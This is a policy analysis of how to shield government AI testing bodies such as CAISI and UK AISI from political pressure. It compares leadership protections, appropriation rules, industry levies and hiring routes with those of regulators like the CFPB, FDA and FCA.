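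Select committees question the government's candidates for many public appointments but cannot block them. In 2016 the Education Committee declined to endorse Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools, and the education secretary appointed her anyway. To give a committee the power to block decisions about UK AISI's leadership, a law would have to require the committee's consent to both appointments and dismissals.

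Parliament protects a few officials even more strongly. The head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove them early only if both Houses request it. Because the term cannot be renewed, the holder does not need to please ministers to get a second one. For a testing body, a committee's veto might be more practical, because a few MPs can deal with a serious complaint much faster than two chambers can. Government MPs usually form a majority on select committees, but whips have less control over them there than in the Commons chamber.

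### The case for letting elected leaders choose

Roberts defended his ruling partly on democratic grounds. He argued that if a president can dismiss officials, voters know whom to credit or blame for how government performs. They cannot vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term. He also quoted Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent but had written as a law professor that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's power over it.

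Protection from dismissal covers bad appointees as well as good ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Humphrey was not a neutral expert. He was a former Republican congressman with ties to the timber industry, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed, and he seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty. An administration friendly to AI companies could appoint a CAISI director who avoided awkward tests. With strong protection, that director could stay for years after voters had chosen a president who wanted stricter tests.

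Sotomayor replied that voters' representatives had chosen these protections. Congress passed the laws, and more than a dozen presidents accepted them. With a testing body, elected leaders would still decide what to do about a dangerous model, and voters could better judge those decisions if the government could not dismiss the person who reported the danger.

The democratic argument is stronger on priorities. Whether a small centre should spend its year on bioweapons, cyber-attacks or Chinese models is partly a political choice, and a newly elected government has a fair claim to make it. A law could let ministers set those priorities in public while protecting the director from dismissal over the results. It could also time the terms so that every government can appoint a director. If a US director's four-year term began in January 2030, a year after the next presidential inauguration, the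 president elected in 2028 would choose that director. The president elected in 2032 would work with the same person for about a year before choosing another.

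## Annual appropriations, multi-year money and ring-fences

A testing body may be unable to pay for tests even if its director is protected from dismissal. Governments protect budgets mainly by keeping money available for longer or by barring officials from spending it on other purposes. Neither method helps much if the government refuses to release the money, as the Trump administration did with billions of dollars of foreign aid in 2025.

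### From request to payment

In June 2026, NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan was under review in the executive branch, its 2027 request was before Congress and its 2028 request was in preparation (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The money has to pass through seven stages before CAISI can spend any of it.

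| Stage | Who decides | What can happen to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the request | NIST, then the commerce secretary | Either can lower the figure in private |
| White House review | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | OMB can cut it again or tie it to other priorities |
| Committee bills | House and Senate appropriators | They can cut it, cap it or leave it out |
| Final law | Both chambers and the president | A late law delays any increase |
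| Spending plan | Commerce Department and OMB | Reviews can take months |
| Apportionment, the release of money in instalments | OMB | OMB can hold money back or attach conditions |
| Obligation, a legal commitment such as a signed contract | NIST | Managers can move money to other work |

Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts. Instead, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. The current one expires on 11 December 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked and a shutdown as increasingly possible.

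OMB has asked Congress to prepare a further stopgap lasting until 31 March, with exceptions for programmes that cannot manage on last year's money. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions exceptions for NASA's moon programme and submarines, but not for CAISI. Without an exception, CAISI would wait at least half the fiscal year for its extra $17 million. If Congress extended the stopgap to the whole year, CAISI would probably not get the money at all, because funding increases do not take effect under a stopgap without a specific exception, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains.

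### How long money lasts

Every US appropriation comes with a deadline for obligating the money, or with none.

- **One-year money** lapses if the agency has not obligated it by 30 September.
- **Two-year money** gives the agency another year. In the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) bill for Commerce, the International Trade Administration would get $590 million, of which $102 million would stay available until September 2028.
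- **No-year money** stays available until the agency spends it.
- **Advance appropriations** are sums that Congress approves now for a later fiscal year. Veterans' hospitals get much of their money a year early, so that a late budget does not interrupt treatment.

Congress can choose how long each programme has to use its money. One Senate bill for 2027 would give HIV programmes abroad five years, most other global health work two, and the vaccine alliance Gavi one, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

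CAISI already has a form of no-year money. Congress votes on NIST's laboratory budget every year but has long let NIST keep what it does not spend. The centre needs a new vote each year to pay its staff, but it does not have to rush to spend leftover money in September. Leftover money could also keep some work going during a shutdown. The benefit is probably small, since most of a $10 million budget goes on monthly costs.

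### Ring-fences

A ring-fence can stop a host from spending a testing body's budget on the host's other work, which no-year money does not do. The strength of a ring-fence depends on whether Congress puts it in the law itself.

The explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 appropriations law directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI's share of NIST's AI money was "up to" $10 million. This wording protects AI research from losing money to NIST's other work, but it guarantees CAISI no minimum, so NIST could spend CAISI's share on other AI research.

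Explanatory statements and committee reports are not legally binding by themselves, but agencies mostly follow them because the same committees will decide their money next year. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled Native American children. Committee reports had repeatedly mentioned the programme, but the law gave the service one lump sum and did not name the programme.

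Congress can make a ring-fence binding by writing it into the bill. The Senate's Commerce bill sets aside "not less than" $16.4 million for enforcing certain trade duties against China. A similar clause in NIST's appropriation could require the agency to spend at least $28 million on CAISI. But NIST could not then use the money elsewhere if developers stopped sharing models halfway through the year. Congress could deal with this by letting NIST move the money after notifying the appropriations committees.

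### The 2025 rescission dispute

Even a binding ring-fence protects a testing body only if the executive releases the money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend an appropriation can ask Congress to rescind (cancel) it. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release it. The Senate can pass a rescission bill by a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes.

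In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion in spending, mostly foreign aid. Congress agreed to about $9 billion in July, including $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported public television and radio. Since the 1970s Congress had funded the corporation two years in advance, largely to shield it from political pressure. This meant that the corporation's opponents had to win a vote to take the money away, but the July vote cancelled both years' funding. The corporation announced in August that it would close.

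In late August Trump proposed cancelling a further $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The 45 days would run past 30 September, when much of the money expired, so he could withhold it until it lapsed even if Congress did nothing. Critics call this a pocket rescission. The GAO, Congress's auditor, considered it illegal, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend the order for about $4 billion. The majority indicated that the 1974 act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit.

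A pocket rescission needs money that is about to expire, so NIST's no-year money would be a poor target. OMB could still release it slowly. In February 2026 NCRC, an advocacy group for community lending, reported in *FY 2026 Budget Deal* that OMB had not yet released $298 million of the $324 million that a Treasury lending fund was due for fiscal 2025. The fund had about eight months left of the two years it was given to use that money.

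The 1974 act lets the head of the GAO sue to release withheld money. Trump's nominee for that job is a deputy director of OMB, the office that would be withholding the money. Patty Murray and Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats due to lead the appropriations committees from January, both consider pocket rescissions unlawful, and Akin expects them to insist on restrictions. Passing those would take 60 votes in the Senate and, unless Congress overrode a veto, Trump's signature.

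### CAISI's money, 2024 to 2027

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's figure of $11.0 million may include money from elsewhere in its budget.

Inflation reduces what a flat budget can buy. If CAISI's costs rise by 3% a year, it would have needed $10.6 million in 2026 to buy what $10 million bought in 2024. Its budget would therefore have lost about 6% of its value without any vote to cut it, and another flat year would bring the loss to about 8.5%. At the same rate, the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize would be worth about $17.3 million in 2027 prices by 2032.

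In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies replace old computer systems, also lent $10 million to the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The loan was for building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). It continued after the change of president, and Transformer counts half of it in CAISI's funding this year, which it puts at about $15 million.

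Agencies have to repay the Technology Modernization Fund from their later budgets. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund required at least 50% back on new projects from February 2024, so CAISI probably owes between $5 million and $10 million. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* puts repayment at 20%. If that is the share of the debt already repaid, CAISI has returned between $1 million and $2 million. In June, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered an amendment to H.R. 9363 on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans", but withdrew it.

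A second loan of this size looks unlikely. Congress gave the entire fund $5 million for fiscal 2026, half of what the institute had borrowed, and appropriators in both chambers have proposed the same amount for 2027.

The president's request for $28.0 million would do far more for CAISI than another loan. It is $8 million more than the centre's supporters have so far proposed to authorize in H.R. 9363. The money comes with priorities, including promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, analysing Chinese models, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

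But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with CAISI's budget growing by about 155% and the other programmes shrinking by about 16%. The House committee's bill, dated 15 May, would give the laboratories slightly less, at $725.4 million. The Senate committee released its version on 12 November. Neither bill has become law. If the final law does not ring-fence CAISI's increase, the heads of other laboratories will have good reason to ask for some of it.

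A larger budget for the host agency does not necessarily help the testing body. NIST's overall budget rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, but local projects chosen by individual members of Congress accounted for most of the increase. Funding for NIST's laboratories fell by $13 million.

### UK AISI's settlement

ABC News put the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer said almost six times. The ratios differ because ABC News used CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and Transformer used $15 million, which includes half the loan. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, or £60 million to £70 million. Eight will be the better figure when the loan runs out. If Congress approved the full request, the ratio would fall to about three.

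UK AISI's money comes through a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets until March 2030. The government counts most research as investment, so a research body can qualify for the longer period.

A settlement is only a plan, however. Parliament still votes on spending every year and approves totals for whole departments, so its vote does not protect a unit inside one. The Treasury can ring-fence part of a department's settlement, but usually does so in unpublished letters. No act ring-fences UK AISI's budget, because no act establishes the institute. Any protection it has is therefore an agreement within government, which ministers can change.

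A new government can also cancel plans quickly. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying that its predecessors had not set aside the money. A 2027 review was also due to reset the last year of the day-to-day budgets set in the 2025 review. Still, a British government with a majority can almost always pass its budget, so UK AISI does not face the stopgaps and shutdowns that CAISI does.

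The settlement that covered UK AISI belonged to DSIT, which Burnham abolished in July 2026. When a unit moves, the two departments agree with the Treasury how much money should go with it, and Parliament approves the new totals later in the financial year. UK AISI now competes for money inside the Cabinet Office, which announced in 2025 that it would cut or transfer about 2,100 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce. But there is no public sign that the move has reduced the institute's funding, and in October ministers promised it another £120 million.

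### A $20 million body after a change of government

Suppose a testing body receives $20 million every 1 October and spends it evenly over the year. On 1 February of the testing body's second year, a hostile government takes office. It halves the body's monthly spending and provides no new money for the third year.

On 1 February the body has $13.3 million left for the year. By 30 September it has spent half of that, leaving $6.7 million.

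| | One-year money | No-year money | Four-year settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on 1 February | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million, plus $40 million planned for years three and four |
| Left on 1 October | Nothing | $6.7 million, enough for four months at full speed | Nothing, since the government has reopened the plan |
| If the government had kept to existing plans | $20 million, if the legislature voted for it | $20 million, if the legislature voted for it, plus any savings | $20 million, after a routine yearly vote |

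No-year money gives the body four extra months, or eight if it keeps spending at half its usual rate, which might be long enough for its supporters to win a new appropriation. The settlement offers the most money on paper and helps the body plan, but it gives the body nothing to spend once ministers abandon it.

The body would be much safer if the legislature provided all $80 million at the start as no-year money. It would then have $46.7 million left on 1 October, and to stop it from spending that money the government would have to keep withholding it or win a vote to cancel it. But legislators would lose their yearly chance to ask what the money had achieved. They would also have to guess the cost of testing four years ahead, and Obernolte already thinks CAISI needs about ten times its present budget.

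Advance appropriations would be a reasonable compromise. If the legislature approved each year's money a year early, the body would start its third year with $20 million that the previous legislature had approved. The new government could still try to cancel the money, as Trump did with public broadcasting, but the body would have some warning.

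## Fees and levies outside annual appropriations

Even with advance appropriations, a testing body's money depends on a vote every year. Some regulators avoid that vote by charging the industry they oversee, and one gets its money from the central bank. How independent this makes them depends on who sets the amount and whether the legislature still has to release the money.

| Body | Who pays | Who sets the sum | Does the legislature release it each year? |
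|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (UK) | Financial firms | The authority, after consulting firms | No |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (US) | National banks | The comptroller | No |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | The Federal Reserve | The bureau's director, up to a legal cap | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Reactor operators and other licence holders | Congress, in the commission's yearly budget | Yes |
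| Food and Drug Administration (US), for drug reviews | Drug companies | Congress, in a law it renews every five years | Yes |

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, is among the most financially independent public bodies. Each year it sets its own budget, about £780 million in 2025–26, consults firms on how to share the cost, and bills them. Parliament does not vote on the total. The FCA passes fines to the Treasury after deducting its enforcement costs, so it cannot increase its budget by fining more firms.

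The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of American national banks, charges them fees twice a year, based mostly on their total assets. Congress does not vote on this money, but the president can dismiss the comptroller. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator also charges a levy on its industry, but in March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the regulator and give its work to the Financial Conduct Authority.

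Congress has kept more control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from licence holders, through annual fees and hourly charges for reviews, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates. The fees make the commission cheap to support because they reduce the net cost that counts against appropriators' spending limit. A similar arrangement would help CAISI compete with NIST's other laboratories for funding, but it would not protect CAISI from a Congress that wanted less testing.

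The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also needs Congress's permission each year to collect and spend its drug fees. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, it used leftover fees to keep reviewing drugs but could not accept new applications that required a fee.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and tried to shield it from the president and later Congresses. Its director served a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for cause. The Federal Reserve funded the bureau from the interest it earns on the securities it owns. Because the Federal Reserve normally sends its surplus to the Treasury, taxpayers bore the cost indirectly, and banks paid no levy.

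Each quarter the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked the Federal Reserve for the amount that was "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a yearly cap of 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2022 the cap was about $734 million. The bureau could also keep any money it did not spend.

In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the CFPB director's protection from dismissal but left the bureau's funding alone. The CFPB still did not need Congress to approve its money each year, but the president could now fire at will the official who requested it.

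### The 2024 ruling

Payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding in a lawsuit against its 2017 rule on high-interest loans. The US Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation "made by Law", and a federal appeals court agreed with the lenders that a permanent arrangement letting the agency choose its own sum did not qualify.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purpose for which an agency may spend it. The lenders had argued that each chamber of Congress must regularly get the chance to block an agency's money by doing nothing. Thomas answered that the Constitution sets a time limit, of two years,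 only on money for the army. He added that the first Congress let the customs service and the post office fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected.

Under this reasoning, Congress can give an AI testing body a permanent levy as long as the law names the source and the purpose. The court's June 2025 ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* also supports such a levy. It upheld a compulsory charge on telephone companies even though the Federal Communications Commission, rather than Congress, works out how much to collect.

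### A lower cap and no requests

Russell Vought, who also ran the Office of Management and Budget, became the CFPB's acting director in February 2025. He requested no funding for the next quarter, saying the bureau had ample savings. The law requires the director to take savings into account, so the savings, which had kept the staff paid, gave him a reason not to request more.

In July 2025 Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5%. Republicans put the change in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They had first tried to lower the cap to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian decided that this could not pass that way. At 6.5%, the 2022 cap would have been just under $400 million. A standing source of money is safer than a yearly appropriation mainly because Congress has to pass a bill to reduce it, but a simple majority can be enough to do so.

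### The argument over "earnings"

The 2010 act funds the CFPB from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Within a week of the Supreme Court ruling, the retired Harvard law professor Hal Scott argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the Federal Reserve no longer had any such earnings. Since 2022 it had been paying banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on its securities. Its net interest loss in 2024 was just over $68 billion.

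In 2024, several companies that the CFPB was suing argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only from its profits. The bureau opposed this argument, but under Vought it reversed its position and asked the Justice Department for a ruling. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025) concluded that the "earnings" available to the bureau meant profits after interest costs. If the Federal Reserve had no profits, it could transfer nothing, and the bureau would have to ask Congress for money. Vought wrote to the appropriators, but his letter did not request any money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025), on the law blog Credit Slips, blamed the crisis entirely on Vought, since nobody had required him to abandon the bureau's earlier position.

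The bureau's staff union was already suing to stop Vought from dismantling the agency. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in, and that the CFPB had to keep asking for funds. Ten days later Vought requested $145 million under protest. A judge in California reached the same conclusion in March 2026 and one in Oregon did in September, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The Oregon judge noted that the Justice Department's reading deducted interest but no other expenses, and would make the bureau's budget rise and fall with interest rates. By then the Federal Reserve could pay under either reading.

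It is unclear whether the government is still contesting these rulings. According to the *National Law Review* article, the CFPB has appealed none of them. But NCRC's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila's Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026), published by one of the plaintiffs, includes a law firm's report of an appeal in the California case in May. The bureau may have dropped it since.

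### What the money bought in 2026

The court orders did not restore the budget, because the director still decides how much is necessary. Vought requested $75.8 million for the April–June quarter of 2026. He told the Federal Reserve that he thought the bureau could do its legal duties with a "significantly smaller budget", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year* (2026). In July the bureau requested $51.7 million, again citing the court's injunction (CFPB's *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026)). Its requests for fiscal 2026, with nothing in the first quarter, totaled $272.5 million. It had received $248.9 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2025 alone.

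In June an appeals court stopped the administration from firing nearly two thirds of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The workforce still shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It used to open between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year, but has opened only one under its new priorities. The fine in that case was $1, according to Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*.

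The CFPB had a statute and permanent funding, and its savings outlasted its acting director's first refusals to ask for more. A testing body with the same protections would still stop testing if its director told the staff to stop. However, the CFPB's funding design has kept recovery possible, because a future director could request the full amount under the cap in the next quarter without waiting for Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, has needed an appropriation since 1995 and has not received one.

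Vought is no longer acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and Trump's nominee, Bruce Johnson, was awaiting confirmation in the autumn. In June, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to fully restore the bureau's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Maxine Waters, who hopes to chair the House Financial Services Committee from January, also wants permanent independent funding for the bureau. Such a law is unlikely without support from Republicans and Trump, according to the National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee*.

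An AI statute could avoid two of the bureau's problems with better drafting, though it could not make a hostile director spend the money well. It could require a fixed amount to be transferred automatically each quarter, without a request, and tie that amount to a figure that lawyers cannot easily reinterpret.

### The drug-fee baseline

When a levy brings in money, legislators are tempted to cut the body's public funding by the same amount. The drug industry anticipated this in 1992, when it agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide on drugs faster. The companies wanted their money to add to public funding, so Congress attached conditions to the fees. These still apply and now use fiscal 1997 public funding as the baseline.

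The FDA must refund its drug fees if Congress's appropriation for the agency's salaries and expenses, excluding fees, falls below the 1997 amount adjusted for inflation. The agency must also keep spending at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation, with a small tolerance.

Suppose CAISI's baseline was $10 million, costs had since risen by 30%, and developers paid a levy of $100 million. Congress would have to appropriate at least $13 million for CAISI to keep the levy. If Congress appropriated $12 million, CAISI would lose the whole levy, so a $1 million shortfall would reduce its total funding by $101 million.

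This threat works well on drug companies because they cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, so they lobby Congress to keep the appropriation above the line. AI developers can release a model without any test, and some would be glad to stop paying. A hostile Congress could then cancel a large levy by trimming a small appropriation. A safer version would reduce the levy in proportion to the shortfall. In the example, an appropriation one thirteenth too small would cost CAISI about $7.7 million of its $100 million.

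### Whether fees bend decisions

Fees from drug companies now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays the same amount whether or not the agency approves its product, so the FDA has no direct financial reason to approve it. But the agency negotiates the terms of each five-year renewal of the fee program with the industry, including deadlines for its reviews.

FDA drug reviews became much faster after the fees began. The GAO found in 2002 that 3.10% of new drugs approved in the eight years before fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a severe warning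 later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and Carpenter's team corrected errors but stood by the main result. If that result is right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees.

AI developers would probably ask for the same promise of deadlines, since a delayed release costs them money. A law creating a levy could exclude such deadlines, or let testers publish a result marked as unfinished when a deadline arrives.

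In a more worrying case from banking, the Office of Thrift Supervision charged fees to the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years, yet the office took hardly any formal action until 2008, the year the bank collapsed. Banks could also change supervisors, as the huge mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the thrift office. The thrift office believed in light regulation anyway, so nobody can say how much the fees mattered. Congress abolished the office in the same law that created the CFPB.

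The danger there was that the supervisor could lose a large customer. The FCA faces much less of that risk, because it oversees tens of thousands of firms and a British firm cannot choose another conduct regulator. An AI testing body would collect fees from only a handful of companies, and any of them could give its models to another country's testers first.

### Dividing a levy among AI developers

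The usual way to share a levy is to fix the budget first and then divide it. Each firm pays the budget multiplied by its share of some base, such as revenue:

fee = budget × (firm's base ÷ total base of all firms)

Suppose the budget is $100 million, the amount the draft Great American AI Act would authorize for CAISI each year, and five developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the fee base. They would pay $40 million, $30 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million. If the largest developer then left, the other four would have to cover the whole budget, and each of their fees would rise by two-thirds.

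| Developer | Share at first | Fee at first | Share after A leaves | Fee after A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $40 million | – | – |
| B | 30% | $30 million | 50% | $50 million |
| C | 15% | $15 million | 25% | $25 million |
| D | 10% | $10 million | 16.7% | $16.7 million |
| E | 5% | $5 million | 8.3% | $8.3 million |

When A leaves, the other firms' fees rise by two thirds, though none of them has grown and the testers have one fewer developer to deal with. B now pays half the budget. If E had left instead, the other fees would have risen by only about 5%. The law could instead fix the rate each firm pays, but then the testing body would lose $40 million when A left.

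As American nuclear reactors closed, fewer remained to share the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, and in 2019 Congress limited the annual fee per reactor to roughly its 2015 level plus inflation. A limit like this protects the remaining payers, but taxpayers have to cover the shortfall or the regulator has to shrink. An AI testing body could save part of its levy in good years to reduce later shortfalls, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

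Charging developers according to their sales in the country would make leaving expensive, since a firm would have to give up its customers there as well as move its offices. But the government would have to decide which sales count, because Google and Microsoft earn most of their revenue from products other than AI, while a smaller company may sell little else. A fee based on the computing power used for training would be closer to what the testers worry about, but only the developer can measure that accurately. A fee for each test would be the worst choice while testing is voluntary, because a company could avoid it by submitting nothing.

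Developers can fairly object to paying for tests of foreign models. The makers of the Chinese systems that CAISI tests may have no American revenue on which to charge a fee, so American companies would be paying for tests of their competitors. Public money could reasonably pay for those tests, since the results mostly serve the government.

### Charges on AI developers so far

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act charges frontier developers for oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills the banks and insurers it supervises.

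New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file a statement with the department about who they are and who owns them, and to pay a "pro rata assessment" towards the cost of administering those filings, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The charge applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. "Pro rata" means that firms pay in proportion, but the phrase alone does not specify in proportion to what. The department has broad power to write rules for the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may have to decide this itself.

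If a developer just above the revenue threshold paid 5% of a $100 million levy, it would spend 1% of its revenue. New York's charges should be far smaller, because the office collects disclosures and incident reports and does not test models. The state legislature must also appropriate the department's spending, so the arrangement is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's than to the FCA's. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could end the charge.

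The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The EU budget funds the office, and the AI Act does not impose a general levy on model developers. The Commission can fine developers, but the office does not keep the money.

The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Each platform's fee depends on its number of European users and cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a platform that loses money pays nothing and profitable ones make up the difference. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled their fees because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

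A profit cap would suit AI poorly because some leading developers have spent more on computing than they earned. In the five-firm example, if A made a loss, its fee would fall to zero and the others would pay two thirds more, as if A had left, even though A would still be releasing models for the testers to examine.

UK AISI could not charge developers a compulsory levy without Parliament's authority. Ministers would have to include the levy in the kind of AI bill they have been postponing since 2024.

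## Hiring, pay and computing power

A levy can guarantee a testing body's income, but to run tests the body also needs specialists whom AI companies want to hire, enough computing power to run each test many times, and secure rooms for the most sensitive work. A government that wants fewer tests can stop hiring without cutting the budget.

### Competing with the laboratories for staff

UK AISI pays researchers below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty".

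British civil service pay scales would not normally allow £145,000 for a researcher without a management job. The institute has advertised jobs at that level by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary salary, and at the top level the allowance is more than half of the total. This arrangement did not require an act of Parliament, so ministers could end it without one.

Britain's advantage comes from paying for more people, not from higher salaries, since the pay ceiling for most US federal specialists is just under $200,000. If a CAISI tester cost $250,000 a year including benefits and office costs, 30 of them would use up $7.5 million of the centre's $10 million.

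In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more elsewhere. According to FedScoop, he said he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and that this would take resources. Money may not be enough, and Transformer suggests that a statute could help by making the centre look more stable to applicants.

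### How the US government can hire testers

Federal agencies normally advertise a job, rank the applicants and pay the person they hire on a standard scale. NIST has used broader pay bands since the 1980s, but its maximum pay is much the same. Hiring can take months, and a researcher with a company offer may not wait. Congress and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, have therefore created several ways to bypass the normal process.

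| Route | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Permanent staff with protection from dismissal after a probationary period | Slow, with limited pay |
| Direct hire | An agency can skip the ranking of candidates; since 2023 this has covered AI specialists across the government | The usual pay limits still apply |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | Up to two years, with a possible two-year extension; the home employer can keep paying | Private companies cannot use it |
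| Loan from another agency | Quick access to weapons or cyber specialists who already hold clearances | The lending agency can take them back |
| Special appointment under H.R. 9363 | Exemption from the normal hiring and pay rules | At most 15 people |

Staff loans can also leave a testing body short of people. If CAISI has about 30 people, as outside reports imply, the White House's reported plan to borrow three of its senior officials would take about a tenth of its staff.

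### The 15 experts in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary appoint scientists and engineers outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Fifteen experts at that rate would cost roughly $4.4 million a year, more than a fifth of the $20 million the bill would authorize. They would earn far more than their colleagues, which is one reason Congress usually limits such appointments.

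Read literally, the House Science Committee text might cap the centre's entire staff at 15. It says that the secretary shall appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", but the same subsection also covers the centre's other employees. Nobody seems to intend this cap, and NIST would still have its own power to hire, but replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would remove the doubt.

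The bill also does not specify whether the limit applies to experts employed at one time or to appointments over the life of the law. A hostile secretary could choose the second, stricter reading. If each expert served for two years, fifteen appointments would then provide an average of only six experts at a time over the five years before the section expires.

Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have let the centre hire "a sufficient number" of technical experts, according to the House Science Committee record. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reports. A legislature could avoid guessing by capping these hires at a share of the staff, or by letting the secretary raise the cap after notifying Congress.

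Two other clauses would help the centre find staff. The secretary's annual report would have to recommend ways to fill staffing gaps, such as fellowships or rotations from other agencies. The director could also exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in foreign adversary countries, so UK AISI could lend testers to CAISI and learn how it works.

### Headcounts and departures

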